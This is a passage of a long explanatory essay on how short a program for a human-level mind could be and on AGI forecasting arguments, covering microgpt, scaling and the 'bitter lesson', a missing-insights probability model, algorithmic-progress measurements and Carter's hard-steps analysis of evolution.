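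Legg also shows that the exceptions can be extremely rare in practice. He describes a short predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data. It eventually learns any sequence whose first n bits some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. A sequence that defeats it would be practically impossible to compute. But although the predictor is short, it needs more than 10^60 steps by the hundredth bit, so nobody can run it for long.

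The limit matters again if the predictor has to be fast, because the sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also quick to generate. Cryptographic pseudorandom generators are a more familiar example. They are short and fast, but no known practical method can predict their output. People can't predict it either, so a human-level mind doesn't need to learn every pattern, even among those of a few thousand bits. We can therefore infer very little from Legg's theorem about the minimum length of a program for a human-level mind.

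A formal system of mathematics can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n once n exceeds some threshold, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits. He inferred that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems right if the predictors must come with such a proof, but engineers rarely ask for one. They could understand a learning algorithm well without being able to prove that it never fails on a whole class of sequences.

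### Useful programs don't have to be perfect

Many problems in planning and design become drastically harder as they get larger, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the results showing this usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method solves every large case quickly, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. The paper is replying to some critics of AI forecasts, who argue that even a very intelligent machine would achieve little because much more computing power would let it solve only slightly larger problems.

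The same reasoning applies to AIXI and to Legg's slow predictor. A program that usually finds good answers may run billions of times faster than one that always finds the best answer. It may also be longer, because it needs shortcuts suited to the problems it will be given. The need to find those shortcuts can make the search for the program harder.

### Too simple to design

Engineers can build nuclear reactors and microchips but not a butterfly that feeds, flies and lays eggs. Besides the usual explanation that a butterfly is too complex, a less obvious one is that human designers can't do as much as living things do with so few instructions. An artificial kidney can filter blood, but each natural kidney contains about a million copies of its filtering unit, all grown from the same single cell that produces the rest of the body.

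The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which needs to move towards oxygen, is an example of such a design. An engineer might put oxygen sensors around the cell, compare their readings and switch on propellers on the side with less oxygen. The bacterium has a simpler solution, which uses growth in place of the sensors, controller and motor. Its cells twist as they grow, and when food is short they keep growing without fully separating, forming chains in a tangled clump. Because the ends of the chains can't rotate, the twisting pushes loops of cells out of the clump. Cells with more oxygen grow faster, so more loops form on that side and the colony spreads towards the oxygen.

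A design in which one process does several jobs is hard to find for the same reason that blind search takes so many tries. A team can test a separate sensor, controller and motor one at a time. If one process does all three jobs, a change that improves one may spoil the other two, and a half-finished version may do nothing useful. A shorter program can therefore take longer to design than a longer one that does the same thing.

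But people do invent very simple mechanisms. Many washing machines lock their doors with a wax motor, in which an electric current heats a small capsule of wax that expands and pushes out a pin. When the current stops, the wax cools slowly, so the door stays locked for a short time without a separate timer. Programmers can also do a lot with very little code. *.kkrieger*, a shooting game with textured levels, several weapons, enemies and music, takes up less than 100 kilobytes because it generates most of its content from short rules. There are also contests for animations that fit in four kilobytes. One reader who tried to solve the bacterium's problem before seeing the answer suggested a creature that either eats or twitches at random, which is close to how another bacterium, *E. coli*, finds food.

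These examples show that human designers can write short programs when they have a reason to. They usually don't try, because storage is cheap and a program made of separate parts is easier to fix. All of the examples are far less capable than a butterfly, so there may still be short designs that people can't find. This matters for AI mainly if a mind only works as a program whose parts depend heavily on each other. If a longer program with more independent parts also works, developers can look for that instead.

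### A language model in 200 lines

The code for a learning program can be short. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, trains and runs a small language model in a single file of 200 lines. It reads a list of 32,000 names and learns to predict each letter from the letters before it. It adjusts its 4,192 weights by a form of gradient descent after each of 1,000 names. The average error falls from about 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among eleven. The program then generates new names such as "karia" and "vialan".

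Even an expert's best effort to write a short program gives only an upper limit on K. Karpathy describes the file as the full algorithm and everything else as "just efficiency". The day before he released it, he had released a version with 243 lines. *Karpathy's Ultimate Reduction* (gu-log, 2026) quotes him as saying of that version, "I cannot simplify this any further." *The Illustrated MicroGPT* reports that he then noticed he could simplify the part that calculates the adjustments, which removed 43 lines. A commenter on his code claims to have written a similar program in 117 lines, though with several changes to the design.

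The line count leaves out several things that a working language model needs.

The data, a list of names, takes up over 200 kilobytes, about twenty times as much as the code. Large models learn from a substantial part of the internet.

**Software.** *microgpt* uses no added libraries, but it needs Python, whose interpreter has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. *microgpt* doesn't need most of that code, and readers have rewritten the program in more basic languages, so its true hidden length is probably much less than the interpreter's.

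**Hardware and efficiency.** One reader reported that a version of the code using a standard numerical library ran about 250 times faster, at 0.15 milliseconds per training step, which implies nearly 40 milliseconds for the original. GPT-2, an early large language model, had 1.6 billion weights, about 380,000 times as many as the original. If the time grows in proportion, the original code would need around four hours to learn from one short name at that size. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* that a script that trains a neural network looks simple until you have to write the code that manages the memory and processors of the graphics chip underneath.

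Karpathy calls his 200-line program the result of a "decade-long obsession" with reducing language models to their essentials, and he was only shortening a method that already worked. The program's length doesn't reflect how many other network designs and training methods researchers tried before they found one that worked.

A program that needs a lot of computation also takes longer to find, because researchers have to run each candidate to test it. Goertzel recalls that in the mid-1990s it took about three hours on a fast workstation to train a network of about 35 neurons. He thinks many of the old ideas were sound, but nobody could refine them when each trial was so slow. Faster computers can therefore help researchers find a program sooner, even without new ideas, which supports Shulman's argument from computing power. How much they help depends on whether researchers already know roughly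 what to try.

### How long the first program will be

John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, now works on AGI and expects the code for it to be tens of thousands of lines long, few enough for one person to write. At 40 characters per line, 30,000 lines would take up 1.2 megabytes, compared with about 78 megabytes of useful DNA in the human genome. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, expects the essential algorithm to be much shorter and to look simple in hindsight.

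Both expectations are plausible, given how much a short program can learn from data. But neither Carmack's line count nor Turing's estimate includes the work of discovering what to write. An algorithm that seems simple in hindsight may not have stood out before anyone knew it worked.

Goertzel expects the first AGI to be messy. His interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that people would build it the easiest way, by scaling up something very simple. Goertzel replied that inventors usually cobble something together from whatever they have and find the elegant version later. The first proof of a theorem is often long and ugly, and early quantum theory was a patchwork of classical ideas until Heisenberg and Schrödinger replaced it. He agrees that AGI would be simple on a big enough computer, and gives AIXI as an example. But he thinks much of the complexity in present AI systems comes from working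 around limited hardware, so a simpler design may not be practical until hardware improves.

Goertzel's own project, Hyperon, combines logical reasoning, neural networks and simulated evolution, so he has a stake in the first AGI being a hybrid. The history of language models partly supports Docker, since a fairly uniform network trained on more and more text overtook systems with many hand-built parts. That history also fits Goertzel's pattern, because the hand-built systems came first. If he is right about AGI, its developers may build it with a program many times longer than the shortest one that would work, without learning how short a program for a mind can be.

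## What it means to expect a mind "by default"

Benson-Tilsen's fifth premise is that it would be odd to get a strong mind "by default". In the broadest sense, "by default" means that developers get the mind without first understanding how it works, as they might with the cobbled-together AGI that Goertzel expects. But someone who expects a mind by default could be making any of four more specific claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

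| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power and data, applied to existing methods, will produce a strong mind | Larger systems stop gaining the abilities that matter |
| Research | The field will get there by carrying on as it is, including whatever new ideas that takes | The missing ideas are many, or come slowly |
| No obstacle | Nobody can see anything in the way, so it will happen | Projects with no visible obstacle often fail |
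| Presumption | People should assume that a strong mind is coming until someone shows otherwise | The opposite assumption is at least as reasonable |

Benson-Tilsen rejects the scaling claim but accepts a slow version of the research claim. In a later comment under his essay, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at around 20%, because researchers would have had more time to improve their algorithms. He doubted that even a training run of 10^30 operations would be enough for AGI without much of that improvement. Demski expects powerful AI much sooner, but in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he agrees that human performance is a ceiling for a network trained only to predict human writing. So neither relies on scaling alone, and they disagree mainly about how fast research will provide what scaling doesn't.

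Tarleton asked Benson-Tilsen whether LLMs or AlphaZero had come about by default. They did under the research claim, since continued research produced them, but only partly under the scaling claim, because somebody first had to invent the network designs and training methods that developers then scaled up. Few people would have predicted LLMs from a lack of visible obstacles, because most researchers thought they saw many.

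### The case from computing power

Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for relying on computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods with more computing power later overtake these programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

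Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concluded that programmers should build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or other agents, not their own versions of those ideas. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep using more computing power. His distinction between methods and contents is much like the one between a short learning algorithm and the rich brain state it produces.

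TsviBT accepts this history but rejects the conclusion some people draw from it, that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. Somebody still has to invent the general methods. Sutton's examples support this point. Speech recognition needed hidden Markov models, a statistical way to infer a sequence of words from a sequence of sounds, and computer vision needed convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter all over an image. But the examples also suggest that a field can make a lot of progress with a few such methods. We can't tell from this history whether the present forms of search and learning are enough for a mind. Sutton wanted programs that "can discover like we can", but he didn't claim that anyone had built one.

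OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used a design from 2018. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern took this as evidence for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. He argued that once researchers have found a design that they can apply uniformly and enlarge, bigger networks with more data will develop more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on everything in their training. The hypothesis therefore allows for at least one insight, in finding the design. Gwern thought DeepMind held a weaker version, expecting to invent the parts of a brain-like system one by one and then enlarge each of them.

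Gwern explains why predicting text might lead to thinking by following a model's errors as they shrink. A program that has no information about English needs 8 bits to specify each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to below 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People who do the same task get to about 0.7 bits. The remaining gap consists largely of rare, difficult cases. A model that always chooses the right pronoun for a character called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses between "he" and "she", and keeping track of whether someone in a story is still alive saves even less. To predict as well as people do, a model would have to get all of these cases right, and Gwern argues that this would require real understanding.

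Before GPT-3, Gwern had never found this argument convincing, though he saw no flaw in its logic. AIXI would also be intelligent, but nobody can run it. A text predictor might need more text than exists, or use up its capacity memorising facts. GPT-3 reduced these doubts because its error continued the downward curve set by smaller models, though Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when its new abilities would appear. The argument shows what a perfect imitation of human prediction would require, but not how much computing power or data a particular design would need to achieve it.

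Carl Shulman used those amounts in a forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He described a range of possible computing requirements for AGI. At the bottom is the computation in one minute of a fruit fly's life, which is almost certainly too little. At the top is enough to rerun evolution by brute force with a few simple shortcuts, and he found it very implausible that people couldn't do better than that. With little else to go on, he spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in between. He expected the current growth in computing power to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in the following ten years or so. He therefore put about half of his probability on AGI arriving in that period, provided that people ever build it.

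For example, suppose that twelve orders of magnitude remain and computing power grows by six orders of magnitude in ten years. Spreading the probability evenly over the twelve gives a 50% chance of AGI in that decade. If computing power grew only a quarter as fast, as it did for most of AI's history, it would cover one and a half orders of magnitude in the decade, and the chance would be 12.5%.

TsviBT objects that original thought about intelligence isn't growing nearly as fast as computing power. This objection is strongest if computing power can't replace that thought. At the top of Shulman's range, it supposedly can, because brute-force evolution would need few ideas, though TsviBT doubts even this. Lower in the range, each good idea reduces the computing power that AGI requires, so the two are partly interchangeable, and the disagreement is about how much computing power an idea can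 replace.

### When nothing seems to stand in the way

Benson-Tilsen often hears that AGI could now come at any time because researchers have removed the obvious obstacles that held back earlier AI systems. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge doesn't stay up merely because nothing prevents it from doing so. Someone has to design it, and most arrangements of steel would not carry a train. Similarly, most computer programs don't keep gaining new abilities without limit.

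This reply works well against someone whose only evidence is that they can't think of an obstacle, but less well against someone who can point to a record of steady improvement. If engineers extend a bridge by a metre every week and it keeps holding, they have some reason to expect the next metre to hold, even without a theory of bridges, but less reason to expect the bridge to reach the far bank. A neural network also differs from a bridge because training adjusts its parts to make it work better, so its designers don't have to work out each part themselves.

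Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, similarly told Benson-Tilsen that things that grow tend to succeed unless something blocks them. Animal breeders get the traits they want without understanding what their selection changes inside the animal. Benson-Tilsen grants this, but thinks breeding works because evolution has filled the animals' genomes with working designs. He describes two other situations where things "just work". An engineer who has built many similar devices can usually assume that a new one will work, because experience will fill in the details. In a market, many competent people are looking for ways to do things, and they will probably find one if it is feasible. He sees no comparable store of tested content for AGI, because nobody has built anything like it.

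The comparison with breeding supports him less than it did in 2023. He wrote then that researchers were tinkering with circuits that gradient descent had found from scratch, and that he would expect AGI substantially sooner if they were remixing and mutating software copies of whole brains. Developers now often start with a pretrained model, a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski describes how they turn it into a reasoning model. They have it work through problems whose answers a program can check, keep the chains of reasoning that performed well, and train it to reason more like those. This is selection from a large stock of working content, and developers can do it without knowing how the network represents that content.

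The stock that selection starts from may still lack what a strong mind needs. Breeders have turned wolves into very different kinds of dogs, but none of those dogs can talk. A pretrained model learns from what people wrote down, which is mostly the results of their thinking. TsviBT argued in 2023 that a language model's concepts were mostly "in the data" and that it lacked anything as powerful as the processes by which people form and rework concepts. If so, selection will at some point run out of useful variation. But if pretrained models have even weak versions of those processes, selection can strengthen them, and the models are closer to his mutated brain copies than to networks with random weights. His reply therefore has to claim that the stock contains the wrong things, because he can no longer say there is no stock to select from.

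The argument from familiar design depends on the same claim. After several generations of language models, developers know a lot about building the next one. Their experience will help if a strong mind is a further step in that series, but much less if it is a different kind of machine.

The market argument is stronger, although it supports only the research claim. Many capable people are trying to build AGI, so if it needs a few more ideas, someone will probably find them. TsviBT says it is an accounting mistake to conclude from this that the field already has the understanding it needs, because that counts discoveries nobody has made yet. The argument also doesn't establish when that will happen. Physicists and engineers, for example, have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without building a commercial power station.

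One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay gave a better reason for optimism than the absence of obstacles. When experimenters have new parts to combine, they can often find a revealing experiment by intuition, without a theory of how the parts work. They are more likely to need a better understanding after a long time without new parts, when they have already tried many combinations. AI had recently gained many new parts, some of them through blind experiment, so the reader expected at least a few more years of unusually many advances, which might or might not lead to AGI.

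This argument has the advantage of being testable, since on the reader's view the chance of AGI should start to fall if a year or two passes without a significant breakthrough. Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, a little over a year after the essay, are the kind of advance the reader expected. Benson-Tilsen replied to the reader that he wasn't sure they disagreed, since he had allowed a 3% to 10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years.

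### "We just need X"

Another common argument is that present AI lacks only one piece. Suggestions TsviBT has heard include memory, self-play, continual learning and AI systems that do AI research. For instance, someone might argue that present algorithms can learn anything given enough data, and that self-play produces unlimited data. He replies that having a useful example of such a piece doesn't mean having it in its most powerful form. AlphaZero's games against itself are a useful example of self-play, but he thinks evolution and children use a much richer kind, which contains more ideas about how to learn.

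A limited version of an ability such as memory can still bring a large improvement, though the warning is fair that a word like "memory" covers very different abilities. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski describes two cases in terms of the ceiling on what a model can learn. A model trained only to predict text can learn at best what people can write in large quantities. Training on human ratings, an existing method that ChatGPT made prominent in November 2022, raises that ceiling to what people can recognise as a good answer. Training on problems with answers that a program can check raises it further for those problems, and Demski expects some of the improvement to carry over to others.

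Someone who attended a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared this to whack-a-mole, the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but there would probably be others nobody had named yet. On this view, to confidently expect superintelligence soon, someone would need a general understanding of intelligence that covers those as well. Demski replied that when an attempt to make AI more capable fails, researchers can try again as many times as they need. AI systems might also become good enough at research to take over the work.

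Retries mean that no single failure ends the project, but they don't reduce the number of problems or help us estimate how long each will take. Benson-Tilsen also argues that AI may help less than people hope. Suppose one kind of work takes half of the research effort and two others take a quarter each. Cutting the first from 50% to 1% of the original total almost doubles the speed of research, but cutting it again to 0.1% has hardly any effect. To keep accelerating progress, AI would have to speed up every part of research, including coming up with really new ideas.

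### Who has to show what

The presumption claim is about who has the burden of proof. Benson-Tilsen asks people who expect AGI soon to justify their often unstated inference that, because AI succeeds at more and more tasks, it will also succeed at truly creative ones. Tarleton asked him in return why he strongly expects AGI to be far from current techniques. Neither starting point is obviously neutral. Humans exist, so a strong mind is possible, and taking the idea seriously doesn't require extraordinary evidence. But most programs are not minds, so we can't assume that, unless something goes wrong, programmers will produce one.

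A presumption can also be a policy. A government might prepare for AGI within five years while giving it only a 10% chance, because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early. That can be sensible, but the preparations are not evidence that AGI is near.

### Counting the missing insights

TsviBT suggests a way to turn the research claim into a forecast, though he doesn't carry out the calculation. Suppose that AGI needs k more insights, and that they arrive at random, one after another, at an average rate of r per year. The waiting time for the last one then has what statisticians call an Erlang distribution, and the chance of having all k within t years is

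P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

At a rate of 0.2 a year, ten years bring two insights on average, so rt = 2. If k = 3, the bracket is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, the chance is about 32%. The table gives the chance for other cases. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured k or r.

| Insights needed (k) | In sequence, 0.2 a year | In sequence, 0.4 a year | In parallel, 0.2 a year each |
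|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% | 86% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% | 65% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 42% |

When insights come in sequence, uncertainty about k, the number still missing, dominates the forecast. At 0.2 insights a year, going from one missing insight to six reduces the chance of finding them all within a decade from 86% to 1.7%. Two people who agree on the pace of research could therefore have nearly opposite expectations for the next decade. Doubling the rate also has a large effect, but not enough to offset the five extra insights. k is also harder to estimate than the rate, because researchers have a record of past discoveries but no list of the ones they lack.

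How finely someone divides ideas into insights matters less, provided they count past and future ideas in the same way. If we split each of three insights into two smaller ones, k becomes 6, the rate becomes 0.4, and the chance falls from 32% to 21%.

Whether people can look for the insights at the same time makes a much bigger difference. In the last column, a separate group works on each insight, with the same average rate of 0.2 a year, so the chance of having all k insights within ten years is (1 − e^(−2))^k, or 42% for six insights. TsviBT's long forecast therefore depends heavily on his view that many insights must come in sequence.

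The model also shows why he proposed a mixture, with some probability on each of several values of k. At 0.2 a year, ten missing insights would give a median wait of about 48 years, close to his date of 2075, but only about a 0.1% chance of AGI within fifteen years. To get his 3% to 10%, he would have to put some probability on small values of k, but not much. A single missing insight would have a 95% chance of arriving in that time, so at this rate he could give at most about a 10% chance to needing one insight or none. This supports Tarleton's complaint that the forecast doesn't fit such a tentative claim about missing ideas.

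A slower rate would make his numbers more consistent, and he thinks few people are doing the relevant research. He would also let the rate change with the number of people doing it. He expects some researchers to turn to more original work if scaling stalls, which is one reason he considers AGI more likely in 2037 than in 2027.

### How much past progress came from a few ideas

Language models offer some evidence about how often important ideas arrive. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. To find out which ideas were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more computing power it then needed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the improvements reduced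 the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All those tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 together, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The team trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes. LSTMs, a leading design for language before 2017, read text in order and carry a memory forward. Transformers, the design behind today's LLMs, let each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to the training scales of 2023, the researchers estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers. A better balance between network size and the amount of data contributed a factor of 3.7, and the other changes together contributed 2.6.

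These factors multiply to roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total and the better balance for another 16%. So most of the progress the team could reconstruct came from these two changes, and the rest came from many small refinements.

This pattern fits TsviBT's view that significant ideas matter, but ordinary research found both ideas without a general theory of intelligence. Both also proved useful because the computing power used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 352 equals about four years of growth. Gwern claimed that older LSTM networks would probably have worked as well, with more computing power and data. If the extrapolation is right, LSTMs would have been several years behind, and the gap would have kept growing.

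This gives a rough estimate of how much computing power can replace an idea. If the missing ideas are like the Transformer, more computing power can make up for each of them within a few years, and Shulman's argument needs only a modest correction. But some missing ideas may be impossible to replace with any feasible amount of computing power. The experiments can't rule this out, because they measured only how efficiently networks learn to predict text.

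Gundlach and colleagues add a point in Shulman's favour. An idea that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers may need more computing power to notice that it is good. In that case, growth in computing power also helps researchers find more good ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales and describes an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used in training. Forecasters usually treat capability as A × T, so algorithms that are ten times better always give ten times the capability. In the extreme case, capability is min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 has no effect unless T also grows.

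Another possible explanation for the historical pattern, according to the same work, is that researchers developed algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up anyway. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have looked for other ideas and found some that worked at small scales. In that case, the pattern would reflect which ideas people had reason to look for, and algorithms could keep improving even if computing power stopped growing.

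Two major changes in eleven years is a rate of 0.18 a year, close to the 0.2 in the illustrative forecast, but the agreement means little because the rate depends on which changes are counted. Counting only the Transformer gives 0.09. Counting the two changes in training that Demski describes, which he places within four years, gives 0.5, and six insights would then have a 38% chance of arriving in ten years. But a forecast that counts past ideas this generously should count the missing ones the same way, and there may be far more than six.

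The efficiency figures are uncertain too. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, and a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the factor of 352. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and did not test improvements in training data.

### Forecasts as of 2026

Forecasters still differ by many years. According to Benson-Tilsen's summary in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, from July 2025, Demski gave about a 50% chance that a general AI that rapidly improves itself without a fixed limit would exist by 2029. Demski said his views had depended a lot on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo.

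In an interview with Rob Wiblin on 2 July 2026, Toby Ord, an existential risk researcher at Oxford, gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. He defines this as AI that is capable of taking over the world and that doubles the pace of progress in science and technology. He could not rule out its arrival within nine months, a possibility he associated with Kokotajlo, but thought it less likely.

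Ord is uncertain partly because he doesn't know what kind of research remains. It may be mostly hill climbing, where researchers make small changes to current designs and keep those that help. AI systems might soon do much of that work, and progress could then become explosive. Or progress may need rare creative ideas like connectionism, which proposed building intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord was impressed when an AI disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics, but he didn't think AI had yet shown it could produce ideas like connectionism.

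## Whether evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce

In the broadest sense, human minds came about by default, because evolution produced them without a plan or any understanding of intelligence. Many forecasters conclude that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level minds before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, since birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

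### The argument and its strong form

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

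Premise 3 needs support from outside evolution, such as the record of human engineering, which is mixed. Engineers have built aeroplanes that fly faster than any bird, but nobody can build a butterfly. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution, because they would already expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search.

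A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay gave a stronger version of the argument, calling human evolution a strict upper bound on the difficulty of creating AGI and of fitting it into a litre of space on 10 watts of power. The commenter argued that evolution got past every obstacle by "inefficient brute force", so there can't be very many obstacles that are both independent and extremely difficult. The commenter added that evolution did no philosophy, so AI researchers may not need much either.

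Benson-Tilsen agreed that evolution is inefficient and that people will eventually make AGI with far fewer resources, but he objected to "brute force". He replied that evolution searches along many dimensions of design at once and draws on many design ideas already present in genomes and ecosystems. A computer search that kept all of this would need enormous computing power, and dropping parts of it to reduce that need might remove something the search depended on.

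The commenter's upper bound combines two claims of very different strength. The first is that a strong mind does not require planet-sized hardware or thousands of years of experience, because a human brain is small, uses little power and reaches adult competence in about twenty years. That holds however lucky evolution was. The second claim, about how much search it takes to find the design, depends heavily on that luck.

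### What our own existence can tell us

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, simple algorithms for intelligence are common, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life eventually produce such minds. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level minds. In both cases, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that human-level minds evolved on Earth doesn't show that they evolve easily.

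Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Suppose God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who exist. Everyone is in one of those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should also treat your existence as evidence for the outcome with more people. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

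If the relevant observers are all intelligent beings that evolved anywhere, our existence is uninformative under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), because all of them would find that intelligence had evolved, whether it is common or rare. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard.

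Few people would be comfortable with that bet. Under SIA, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also end up certain of it. These results don't refute SIA, and SSA has strange consequences too, but they make SIA a poor basis for a forecast. Without SIA, we have to look at details of the evolutionary record that we would not necessarily observe if intelligence had arisen by luck.

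### Carter's hard steps

The date of our arrival is one such detail. Evolution took about four billion years to produce people, and the brightening sun will probably make Earth unfit for complex life in roughly another billion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter asked why these two timescales are so similar if biological evolution and the ageing of stars have nothing to do with each other. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any planet stays habitable. Nearly all planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late in the habitable period.

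He attributed the delay to a few hard steps, developments that intelligence requires but that would usually take longer than the time available. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time".

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, explains the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by blind trial, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, each of the three hardest locks takes around a quarter of an hour. If the last lock took a million years on average, far fewer people would succeed, but their times for each lock would be much the same. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how difficult a hard step was from the time it took on Earth.

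The date does tell us something about the number of hard steps. With n of them, the chance of finishing all n by time t is roughly proportional to t^n, so most successes come near the end of the habitable period T. The time left over is on average

T / (n + 1)

Carter originally assumed that life on Earth could last as long as the sun, about ten billion years, and that we had arrived about halfway through, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later models lowered the estimate of the time remaining to about a billion years. If the whole habitable period is 5.2 billion years, four hard steps would leave an average of 1.04 billion years after the last one. Published estimates range mostly from four to six steps, but more are possible. With seven steps and 1.1 billion years remaining out of 5.5 billion, about 21% (0.8^7) of the planets that complete all the steps would do so at least as early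 as Earth did.

If evolution had needed hundreds of hard steps to produce us, we would have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. So if the hard-steps model is right, most of evolution's progress happened without extraordinary luck, though the few hard steps may have needed any amount of it.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's reasoning into a statistical estimate. They fixed the list of steps and estimated how long each would usually take. Their longest list had four steps: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They first assumed that every order of magnitude for a step's average waiting time was equally likely, from a few minutes to 10^19 years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record and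 corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step has happened.

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four steps in time | Probability before the dates | Probability after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

On these figures, we may well be alone in the observable universe, which has something like 10^24 stars.

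The result depends heavily on the starting assumption about waiting times. The dates count against short waits, because a step that usually takes a million years should not have taken a billion. But they would look the same whether a step usually takes a trillion years or a million times longer, just as Hanson's successful times look the same whichever lock was last. The dates therefore don't reduce whatever probability someone initially gives to enormous waits. In a version with three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to rule out average waits above about 40 billion years in advance to get even a 10% probability that the chance of success is better than one in ten. They consider such a limit unreasonably strict, given how little anyone knows about these transitions. That is a fair defence of the starting assumption, but it also means that most of the pessimism comes from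 not knowing how long the transitions usually take, and only some of it from the fossil evidence.

### Waiting for oxygen

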